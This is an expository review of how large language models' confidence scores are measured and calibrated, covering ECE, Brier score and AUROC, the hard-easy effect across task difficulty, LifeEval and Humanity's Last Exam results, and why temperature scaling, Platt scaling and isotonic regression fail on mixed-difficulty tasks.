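# Uncertainty estimation and calibration for large language models across task difficulty

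## What calibration and difficulty mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. People ask these models about medicine, law, mathematics and their own computer code, and the answers read just as fluently when they are wrong. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each answer a number that shows how far a reader can rely on it. These numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, which means that they match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 80% should be correct.

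A model's confidence can match its accuracy across a large mixture of tasks but not on the easy tasks or the hard tasks taken separately, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the average. Stating this problem exactly requires defining both confidence and difficulty, and researchers use "difficulty" in at least four ways.

### Confidence in one answer

A model gives an answer a to a question x. A person or a program marks the answer, setting Z = 1 if it is correct and Z = 0 if it is not. A confidence score C is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that Z = 1 for this answer to this question. The score may come from the probabilities of the words in the answer, from agreement among repeated answers, from a percentage that the model writes out (stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence), or from a correctness predictor, a second model trained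 on marked answers. The definitions below apply to all of these scores.

A confidence score applies to one particular answer to a question, while uncertainty covers all the answers the model might give. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as a measure of how widely those possible answers spread, regardless of which one the model gave. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two quantities can differ, although the literature sometimes uses the words interchangeably. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" in 95 of 100 attempts and "Sydney" in the other five. Its uncertainty is low because its answers vary little, but a "Sydney" answer should still get a confidence score close to zero. If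 the same model is asked for any prime number below 100, it might spread its answers over all 25 primes. Its uncertainty is then high, but each of those answers should get a confidence score near 1.

### Calibration, and four measures on ten answers

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c.

The probability in the formula is the fraction of correct answers among all answers with score c. It has to be defined over a group of answers because, as Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, there may be no randomness left once both the question and the answer are fixed, since the answer is either right or wrong. A calibrated model can still make many mistakes, and should be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration also depends on the collection of tasks,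 so a score that is calibrated on one collection may not be calibrated on another.

Ten invented answers are enough to show the usual measures at work.

| Answer | Confidence C | Correct Z | (C − Z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
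| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

**Overconfidence** is mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence is 0.72 and six of the ten answers are correct, so overconfidence is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. A negative value means underconfidence.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

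ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

With one bin for each of the three values in the table, the gaps are |0.75 − 0.9| = 0.15, |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.20 and |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. This is larger than the overconfidence because the ECE adds the gap for the underconfident answers at 0.4, while the overconfidence subtracts it.

ECE depends on how answers are binned. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, divided the confidence range into ten equal intervals and added a separate bin for answers with a confidence of exactly 1, while Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used 15 bins with equal numbers of answers. ECE values from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, and small bins also add sampling error. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models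 via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence scores can produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.99 confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.04.

**The Brier score** is the mean of the last column:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (Cᵢ − Zᵢ)²

Here the Brier score is 2.52 / 10 = 0.252, and lower is better. Its main attraction is that reporting confidence honestly gives the best expected score. If an answer is correct with probability p and has confidence score c, its expected contribution is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when c = p. For that reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure of the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on four-option questions. Guessing at random with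 a confidence of 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

They are only partly right to read a lower Brier score as better calibration. Detommaso and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals the average squared calibration error plus the variation in Z that remains among answers with the same confidence score. In the table the two parts are 0.027 and 0.225, so miscalibration accounts for about a tenth of the total. A model whose answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong has little remaining variation, so it can have a lower Brier score than a better calibrated model.

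**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones:

AUROC = P(C of a random correct answer > C of a random incorrect one) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 11 pairs, and 8 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing calibration map (a function that turns raw scores into corrected probabilities) leaves it unchanged. For example, halving every score in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.625.

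A score can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers at all. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, consider a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy, which in the example is 0.6 for all ten answers. The answers all fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.6, so ECE and overconfidence are both zero. The Brier score also improves, from 0.252 to 0.24. But every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Three of the four measures therefore improve, although the score carries no information about any particular answer.

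Conversely, confidence scores of 0.02 for every correct answer and 0.01 for every incorrect one give a perfect AUROC of 1 but are useless as probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats ranking and calibration as separate goals of evaluation, and it lists most of the methods that rely on agreement among repeated answers under ranking alone. A good ranking result for such a method is not evidence that the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

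### Four meanings of difficulty

**Human labels.** People can rate how hard a task looks, or researchers can count how many people fail it, but these measures are a poor guide to what is hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared a human rating scale for competition mathematics with difficulty estimated from the responses of 35 models to 2,000 questions. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic grading of short answers, found that agreement among human graders on an item did not reliably predict how well models graded it. The paper's explanation is that people disagree where a marking scheme is vague, while models have trouble with things like children's spelling.

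**The failure rate of many models.** Grimbly scored each question of an English multiple-choice test by the share of up to 5,226 models from a public leaderboard that got it wrong, and built a second score from the errors of the other models in the study. The leaderboard models predict a given model's errors less well, so adjusting for the first score may correct too little for difficulty. The other models in the study share many of those errors, so adjusting for the second may correct too much. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object to raw failure rates because a strong model's failure is better evidence of a question's difficulty than a weak model's. They fit a model from educational testing that estimates the ability of each answerer and the difficulty of each question together.

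From here on, difficulty means one model's failure rate over repeated attempts at question x, 1 − P(Z = 1 | x), unless the text names another measure. Difficulty therefore depends on both the question and the model, and even on the language of the question. Grimbly compared the same test questions in English and in 16 African languages, and accuracy on a question in English correlated at only 0.35 with accuracy on its translations.

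Some questions don't provide enough information for anyone to answer them reliably. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers use US life tables to find the probability that the best possible guess falls within the given range, and define difficulty as one minus that probability. The probability averages 56.8% across the test, so even a model that always made the best possible guess would miss the range about 43% of the time.

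The ceiling is harder to determine outside actuarial tables. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote four-option questions that they call unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day. The stronger models' stated confidence on these questions was 25%, but their accuracy was much higher, which suggests that the true ceiling was well above 25%.

A single puzzle can have four different difficulty values, depending on how difficulty is measured. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, *advocaat* is a football coach's surname, an egg liqueur and a lawyer. Three people tried each puzzle, and all three failed on 43 of them. If difficulty is the share of people who fail, each of those 43 puzzles has a difficulty of 1. If it is the share of models that fail,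 the same puzzle could have a difficulty of 0.8. That value assumes that 80% of models fail it, which is plausible because no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) got more than 39.3% of the whole set right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on the set, which is only possible if it solved at least 20 or so of the 43. If it solves this one under four of the six possible orders of the clues, the puzzle's difficulty for the model is 0.33, and the right confidence for the model is about 0.67. The puzzle has one intended answer that the clues determine, so the best possible answerer always finds it, and the difficulty for that answerer is 0. A correction based on the human label would push the model's confidence score towards zero.

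### Calibration within a difficulty band

A difficulty band is a group of tasks of similar difficulty, fixed without looking at the answers being scored. This condition is essential because sorting by outcome would make even the best score miscalibrated. Matta and colleagues note that if a group contains only answers the model got wrong, its accuracy is zero and any score above zero is overconfident.

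The property at issue in what follows is that, for every confidence value c and every band d,

P(Z = 1 | C = c, band d) = c.

Calibration within each difficulty band is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. If answers with score c have accuracy c in every band, they also have accuracy c overall, so the score is calibrated overall. But a score can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in each band. Suppose that answers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 in the table came from easy questions and the other five from hard ones. Accuracy is then 0.8 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. The constant score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but it is underconfident by 0.2 in the easy band and overconfident by 0.2 in the hard band.

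Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give a similar example with two equally large groups of questions. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and 80% are correct overall, but accuracy is 65% in one group and 95% in the other. Their definition also works when the groups are topics or types of user rather than difficulty bands. Detommaso and colleagues imagine a score that is calibrated overall but too low on the capitals of US states and too high on citations for theorems in functional analysis. To fix this, they use multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many groups that may overlap.

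A score can be calibrated within each difficulty band without distinguishing correct from incorrect answers there. If every easy answer in the table is given 0.8 and every hard one 0.4, the scores are calibrated in both bands, and their overall AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.625 for the original scores. Within each band, however, all answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is above 0.5 only because the scores separate easy questions from hard ones.

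*Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a scoring rule for models that may decline to answer. Given a threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining when the probability of being correct is at least t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. Suppose the hard band is the 65% group in the example of Manggala and colleagues. A model that acts on its confidence of 0.8 there answers every question and averages −0.4 per question, while abstaining would score 0.

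*GLiDE* (2026) explains that passing a task to a person works differently because whoever runs the system sets the confidence threshold afterwards and sends a person every answer that falls below it. Someone who accepts answers at 0.8 confidence expects 20% of them to be wrong. If the day's tasks all come from the hard band, 35% of the accepted answers are wrong, and no person checks any of them.

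## How confidence changes as tasks get harder

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, now called the hard-easy effect, in 1977. People's confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than their accuracy does. Several studies have found the same pattern in language models. The size of the effect varies greatly among models, and some ways of sorting questions into easy and hard produce the effect even when the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

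### A test in which only the difficulty changes

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models and collected each model's stated confidence. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were chat models. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the models were overconfident on some sets and underconfident on others. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 36% of 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, with a mean confidence of 86%. On science trivia it was right 97% of the time, with a mean confidence of 92%. The logic puzzles were hard for only some of the models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 97% of them, with a mean confidence of 82%.

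Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in much more than difficulty, so researchers built LifeEval, in which every question gives a person's sex and current age and asks for their age at death. Widening the permitted error from 1 year to as many as 20 makes the question easier without changing anything else about it.

Life tables supply the true probability that a guess is right. For a guess g and a permitted error r, it is

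p = Σᵢ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for ages i from g − r to g + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that a person of that sex and current age survives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers compare the model's confidence with p, so the result doesn't depend on when any one person dies.

When the guess had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. That range covers only three ages, so this confidence implies that, on average, more than one person in nine dies at each age. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest to the easiest questions, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

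To compare models, the researchers fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty and used its slope to measure the hard-easy effect. The slope is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and about 1 if confidence stays the same as tasks get harder, because every point of lost accuracy then adds a point of overconfidence. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models.

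| Model | Type | Hard-easy effect | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Answers with strong signs of memorized life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 53.4% | 53.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 63.6% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
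| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 72.0% | 53.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 59.9% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the models guessed about equally well, close to the ceiling of 56.8%, so the differences in the third column come almost entirely from their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

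Memorization complicates the comparison between the two types, as the last column shows. Life tables are public, and a model that has memorized them can recall the probability instead of estimating it. The researchers used another model to check for this, and it flagged many answers from three of the five reasoning models. But memorization can't explain the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of it, and its effect was still far below that of most chat models. Without the flagged answers, the average effect was 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. However, this left fewer than 50 answers each for o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3's effect rose to 0.412. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is not a guide to current ones.

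### School questions, competition problems and entrance exams

In ordinary tests, questions are hard because the model doesn't know the answer or can't work it out. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged here over the three subjects, when the model answered and stated its confidence in the same reply.

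| Model | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82%, ECE 0.12 | 74%, ECE 0.20 | 49%, ECE 0.37 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72%, ECE 0.17 | 66%, ECE 0.21 | 40%, ECE 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66%, ECE 0.25 | 64%, ECE 0.26 | 36%, ECE 0.49 |

Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-4o's mean confidence on the high-school questions was at most 94%. If most of its calibration error on the expert questions was overconfidence, its mean confidence on them was about 86%, even though its accuracy was 33 points lower than on the high-school questions.

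School level was only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-4o got 95% of high-school biology questions right and 96% of college ones, and its ECE was 0.04 or less on both. Its calibration worsened where its accuracy fell, not at every higher school level. Xu and colleagues also found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than that of people in an earlier experiment by Don Moore and Paul Healy, though the comparison is loose because the people answered different questions. Asking for confidence in a separate prompt, without the answers, reduced the calibration error on expert questions.

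Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, covered a wider range of difficulty. Average ECE across five small open-weight models was 0.110 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 0.359 on MATH500, which has harder problems. It was 0.571 on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 0.632 on the 2025 edition. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. ECE for individual models ranged from 0.018 for Qwen3 4B on GSM8K to 0.899 for Llama 3.1 8B on AIME 2025.

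The researchers calculated these confidence scores rather than asking the models to state them. The formula was 1/(1 + H), where H is the average entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. They note that the result isn't a true probability of being correct. ECE would also rise steeply if the score hardly changed. For example, a score of 0.9 on every problem would give an ECE of zero on a test with 90% accuracy and 0.7 on a test with 20% accuracy. The study is good evidence that this score doesn't fall enough as problems get harder, but it provides little evidence of how overconfident the same models would be if asked to state their confidence.

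The results of *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) seem to point the other way. The study gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams, using three different prompts. With each answer, the model rated its confidence and the question's difficulty from 0 to 10. Accuracy was above 90% where the models were most confident and fell steadily as confidence dropped. The models were also less confident on questions they rated as harder. Godoy concludes that models can judge their own certainty well.

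The second result is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty rating came from the same reply as the confidence. A model could wrongly rate a hard question as easy and report high confidence, and the two ratings would still agree perfectly. Accuracy ranged from 86% on the national exam to 61% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute, but Godoy does not report calibration for each exam. The finding that accuracy rises with confidence is more solid, but it is compatible with a large hard-easy effect.

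### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to regression to the mean, the tendency of an estimate based on imperfect information to lie closer to the average than the quantity it estimates. This explanation doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking, which some psychologists blame for human overconfidence. A hypothetical model that always reports its confidence honestly illustrates how this works.

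1. Half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% right. Its overall accuracy is 60%.
2. The model can't be sure which kind of question it has. Its impression is correct three times out of four.
3. Of the questions that look easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter are hard. The model's accuracy on them is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. On those that look hard it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The model gives exactly these confidence scores, so it is perfectly calibrated.
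4. Among the easy questions, three quarters get a score of 0.75 and one quarter get 0.45. Mean confidence is 0.675 and accuracy is 0.9, so the model is underconfident by 0.225.
5. Among the hard questions the proportions are reversed. Mean confidence is 0.525 and accuracy is 0.3, so the model is overconfident by 0.225.

If the model's impressions were always correct, it would give scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the effect would vanish. If they were uninformative, it would give every question 0.6, and the effect would be as large as possible for a calibrated score.

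The example also shows why Alvorada-Bench doesn't contradict LifeEval. Godoy grouped answers by confidence, which makes the invented model look perfectly calibrated. The same model looks overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones when its answers are grouped by difficulty, as Michael and colleagues did.

The invented model's slope and correlation are close to the averages for the chat models in LifeEval. Its slope is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, compared with 0.732 for the chat models, and its correlation between confidence and the true probability is 0.5, compared with 0.48. But the invented model has an ECE of zero, while the chat models had an average ECE of 0.150 and a mean confidence of 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%. Regression to the mean can explain why confidence responds too little to difficulty, but not why it is too high on average.

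Confidence can also change too little with difficulty because a model uses only a narrow part of the scale. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 and 60 percentage points, and their average confidence was similar although their accuracy differed widely. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. The two would fall equally in a calibrated model, so these models' confidence helped identify doubtful answers but varied too little. People who answered the same kind of problem showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence.

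These two causes need different remedies. A calibration map can stretch a scale that is too narrow, but it can't help the invented model, whose scores are already correct on average, unless it also receives information about difficulty that the scores don't contain.

### Sorting questions by outcome

A sceptic could argue that the hard-easy effect is only an artefact of how researchers sort questions. Suppose someone has to predict 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The best policy is to predict heads every time with 80% confidence. About 80 predictions will be right, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose a researcher labels the correctly predicted flips "easy" and the rest "hard". The predictor will appear underconfident by 20 points on the easy flips and overconfident by 80 points on the hard ones, even though every flip was equally difficult to predict.

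Even a well-calibrated predictor could not have known which flips were hard, because nothing distinguished them in advance. The objection therefore holds against any study that sorts questions by difficulty according to whether the answers it is scoring were right.

A milder version of the problem arises when researchers estimate difficulty from a few attempts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every question and attempts each one five times. On about 26% of the questions, it will succeed three times or fewer just by luck. Its measured accuracy on those questions will be about 55%, so a correct confidence of 80% will look 25 points too high. If the researchers used the five attempts only to choose the questions and then scored new attempts at them, measured accuracy would return to about 80% and the apparent overconfidence would disappear.

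Judging a question's difficulty by how often other people or models get it wrong doesn't always help, because they may all make the same mistake. If everyone knows that a coin is biased towards heads, they will all predict heads and be wrong whenever it lands tails. People who know only that a country's largest city is often its capital will all get France right and Australia wrong. Australia then looks harder than France, although they had equally good grounds for both answers.

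LifeEval avoids the objection because the permitted error, age and sex fix the difficulty before the model answers, and because it compares the model's confidence with a true probability instead of an outcome. In the coin example, this means comparing 80% with 80% on every flip, which gives no hard-easy effect. LifeEval also rules out the explanation that applied to the invented model, which couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones, because the prompt contains everything that determines the difficulty. A model that understood how ages at death are distributed would give a much lower probability of being within one year than of being within twenty.

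Difficulty in LifeEval comes from chance, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Nobody can predict one stranger's age at death to within a year, and most of the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible. A hard mathematics problem has a correct answer, and the model's confidence has to reflect how likely its own reasoning is to be wrong. Good calibration on the first kind of task doesn't guarantee good calibration on the second. Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence was within two percentage points of the true probability on LifeEval, but it was 81% on the law school logic puzzles, of which the model solved only 42%.

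### A fixed exam that became easier

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. It is meant partly to test calibration, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on the exam among six tests for high-risk behaviour. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the models tested at launch got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, so it is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

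The coin objection applies to part of that launch result. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submitted questions passed this filter. One of the filtering models could have been well calibrated across all the submissions, with 80% confidence on each and about 80% of its answers correct. On the questions that remained, its confidence would still have been 80%, but its accuracy would have been close to zero. Later models were not used to select the questions, so their results are better evidence about calibration, although they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

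Those later models have scored much higher on the exam. In August 2025, the top accuracy on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* was 25.3%, which the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes to GPT-5. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% for May 2026. In early December 2026, the top accuracy on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 54.8%. The last column below adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives an upper limit on mean confidence.

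| Board | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| December 2026 | First place | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| December 2026 | Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |

The exam's difficulty for the leading model has fallen from over 0.9 to about 0.45, while its expert-level label has stayed the same. A model's calibration error can fall without its judgement improving. If a model gave 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would drop from 85% to 35% as its accuracy rose from 5% to 55%. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident by marking correct answers wrong. Scale Labs expects such errors to limit the strongest models on the original questions, and the Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version of the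 exam.

Even so, accuracy doesn't determine calibration. On the leaderboard, the second-place model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview differ in accuracy by less than a tenth of a point on the same questions, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%, respectively.

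## Why one correction fails on mixed tasks

The standard way to correct a miscalibrated score is to fit a calibration map to answers labeled right or wrong. The three most common maps use only the raw score as input, so an easy question and a hard question with the same raw score get the same corrected score, even if the model is far more likely to get the easy one right.

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 but is right on 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. This example is enough to show which errors each calibration map can and can't correct.

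### Three calibration maps

Write s for the raw score and g(s) for the corrected one. Two of the maps work with the logarithm of the odds:

logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

The logit is zero at s = 0.5, positive for higher scores and negative for lower ones. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability. For example, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and has a logit of 1.386.

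**Temperature scaling** divides the logit by a single positive number T, the temperature:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. At T = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67.

**Platt scaling** has two numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. With a nonzero shift b, Platt scaling can lower every score, including those that temperature scaling would leave above 0.5.

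**Isotonic regression** fits the non-decreasing step function g that minimises Σᵢ (g(sᵢ) − Zᵢ)², where Zᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, without assuming a formula for g. It starts with the accuracy at each distinct score. Wherever a higher score has a lower accuracy than the score below it, it merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy, repeating this until accuracy never falls as the score rises. In the table of ten answers in the first section, accuracy is 0.5 at scores of 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.75 at 0.9. Nothing needs merging, so the map replaces each score with its accuracy.

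The ECE of those ten answers is now zero, but only because the map has copied their accuracies. A fair test needs new answers, so researchers fit the map on one set and measure calibration on another. For the first two maps, a program searches for the values of T, or of a and b, that give the lowest log loss on the first set:

−Σᵢ [Zᵢ log g(sᵢ) + (1 − Zᵢ) log(1 − g(sᵢ))]

Some researchers minimise ECE instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did so on 1,000 factual questions and ran their main experiments on another 1,000 from the same collection.

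Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared it with more flexible corrections on image and document classifiers. On one image classifier with 100 categories, a single temperature cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%. An extension of Platt scaling with a parameter for every pair of categories overfit a small data set and raised ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues stated that they assumed the answers used for fitting come from the same distribution as the answers to be corrected.

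### What the best possible map returns

Suppose the fitting set is unlimited and the map can take any shape. At a given score s, the average squared error is smallest when g(s) equals the fraction of correct answers among all answers with that score, and log loss has the same minimum. Splitting those answers by difficulty band d gives

g(s) = P(Z = 1 | s) = Σ_d P(d | s) · A_d(s)

Here P(d | s) is the share of answers with score s that come from band d, and A_d(s) is their accuracy. The best map therefore returns the average of the bands' accuracies weighted by P(d | s), which depends on the mixture of tasks in the fitting set.

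The correction g(s) equals the pooled accuracy at score s, so the pooled error is zero by construction. The error in difficulty band d is g(s) − A_d(s), where A_d(s) is the accuracy in that band at that score. This error is zero in every band only if accuracy at score s is the same in all of them. If accuracy differs, no function of s alone can be correct in every band, because it assigns the same value to every answer with that score.

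If the fitting set holds 100 easy and 100 hard questions, the invented model answers 95 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones correctly, so the best single corrected score is 135/200 = 0.675. Temperature scaling reaches it with T = 1.90, Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.66, and isotonic regression by setting the score to the pooled accuracy. The pooled ECE falls to zero, but the corrected score is 27.5 points too low on the easy questions and 27.5 points too high on the hard ones. Any other single score would be off by more than 27.5 points in one of the two bands, because their accuracies are 55 points apart.

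The loss does show up in the Brier score, which is 0.219 with the single corrected score and would be 0.144 with scores of 0.95 and 0.40. The difference of 0.076 is the square of the 27.5-point error. This kind of error, called grouping loss, arises when answers share a score but differ in their true probability of being correct. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) found it in image and language classifiers, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to models that generate text.

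Real models can come close to the invented one. Shen (2026) collected the stated confidence of 11 open-weight models on two multiple-choice tests in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. ARC-Challenge has grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Google's Gemma 3 4B got 73% right on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.22, and 41% right on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 0.54. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 95% on both tests. A calibration map fitted to equal numbers of questions from each test would then return roughly 57%, which is about 16 points too low for ARC-Challenge and 16 points too high for TruthfulQA.

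Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, measured the cancellation directly. They trained small models to choose among listed options and tested them on about 308,000 decisions in four subject areas. The table shows the smallest model's results before and after scaling with a single temperature of 1.108, fitted on separate data.

| Subject area | Accuracy of the released model | ECE before | ECE after |
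|---|---|---|---|
| General | 72% | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 89% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 68% | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 74% | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All together | 83% | 1.07% | 0.28% |

The pooled ECE of 0.28% is lower than the ECE in any of the four areas because errors in opposite directions cancelled within the bins. After the correction, the model was still overconfident by 1.4 points on general decisions but had become underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones. These errors are small, and for the middle-sized of the three models, the temperature improved calibration in every area. The areas are also not difficulty bands. Accuracy was almost the same on financial and general decisions, but the errors had opposite signs, so a correction based on difficulty alone would not have separated them.

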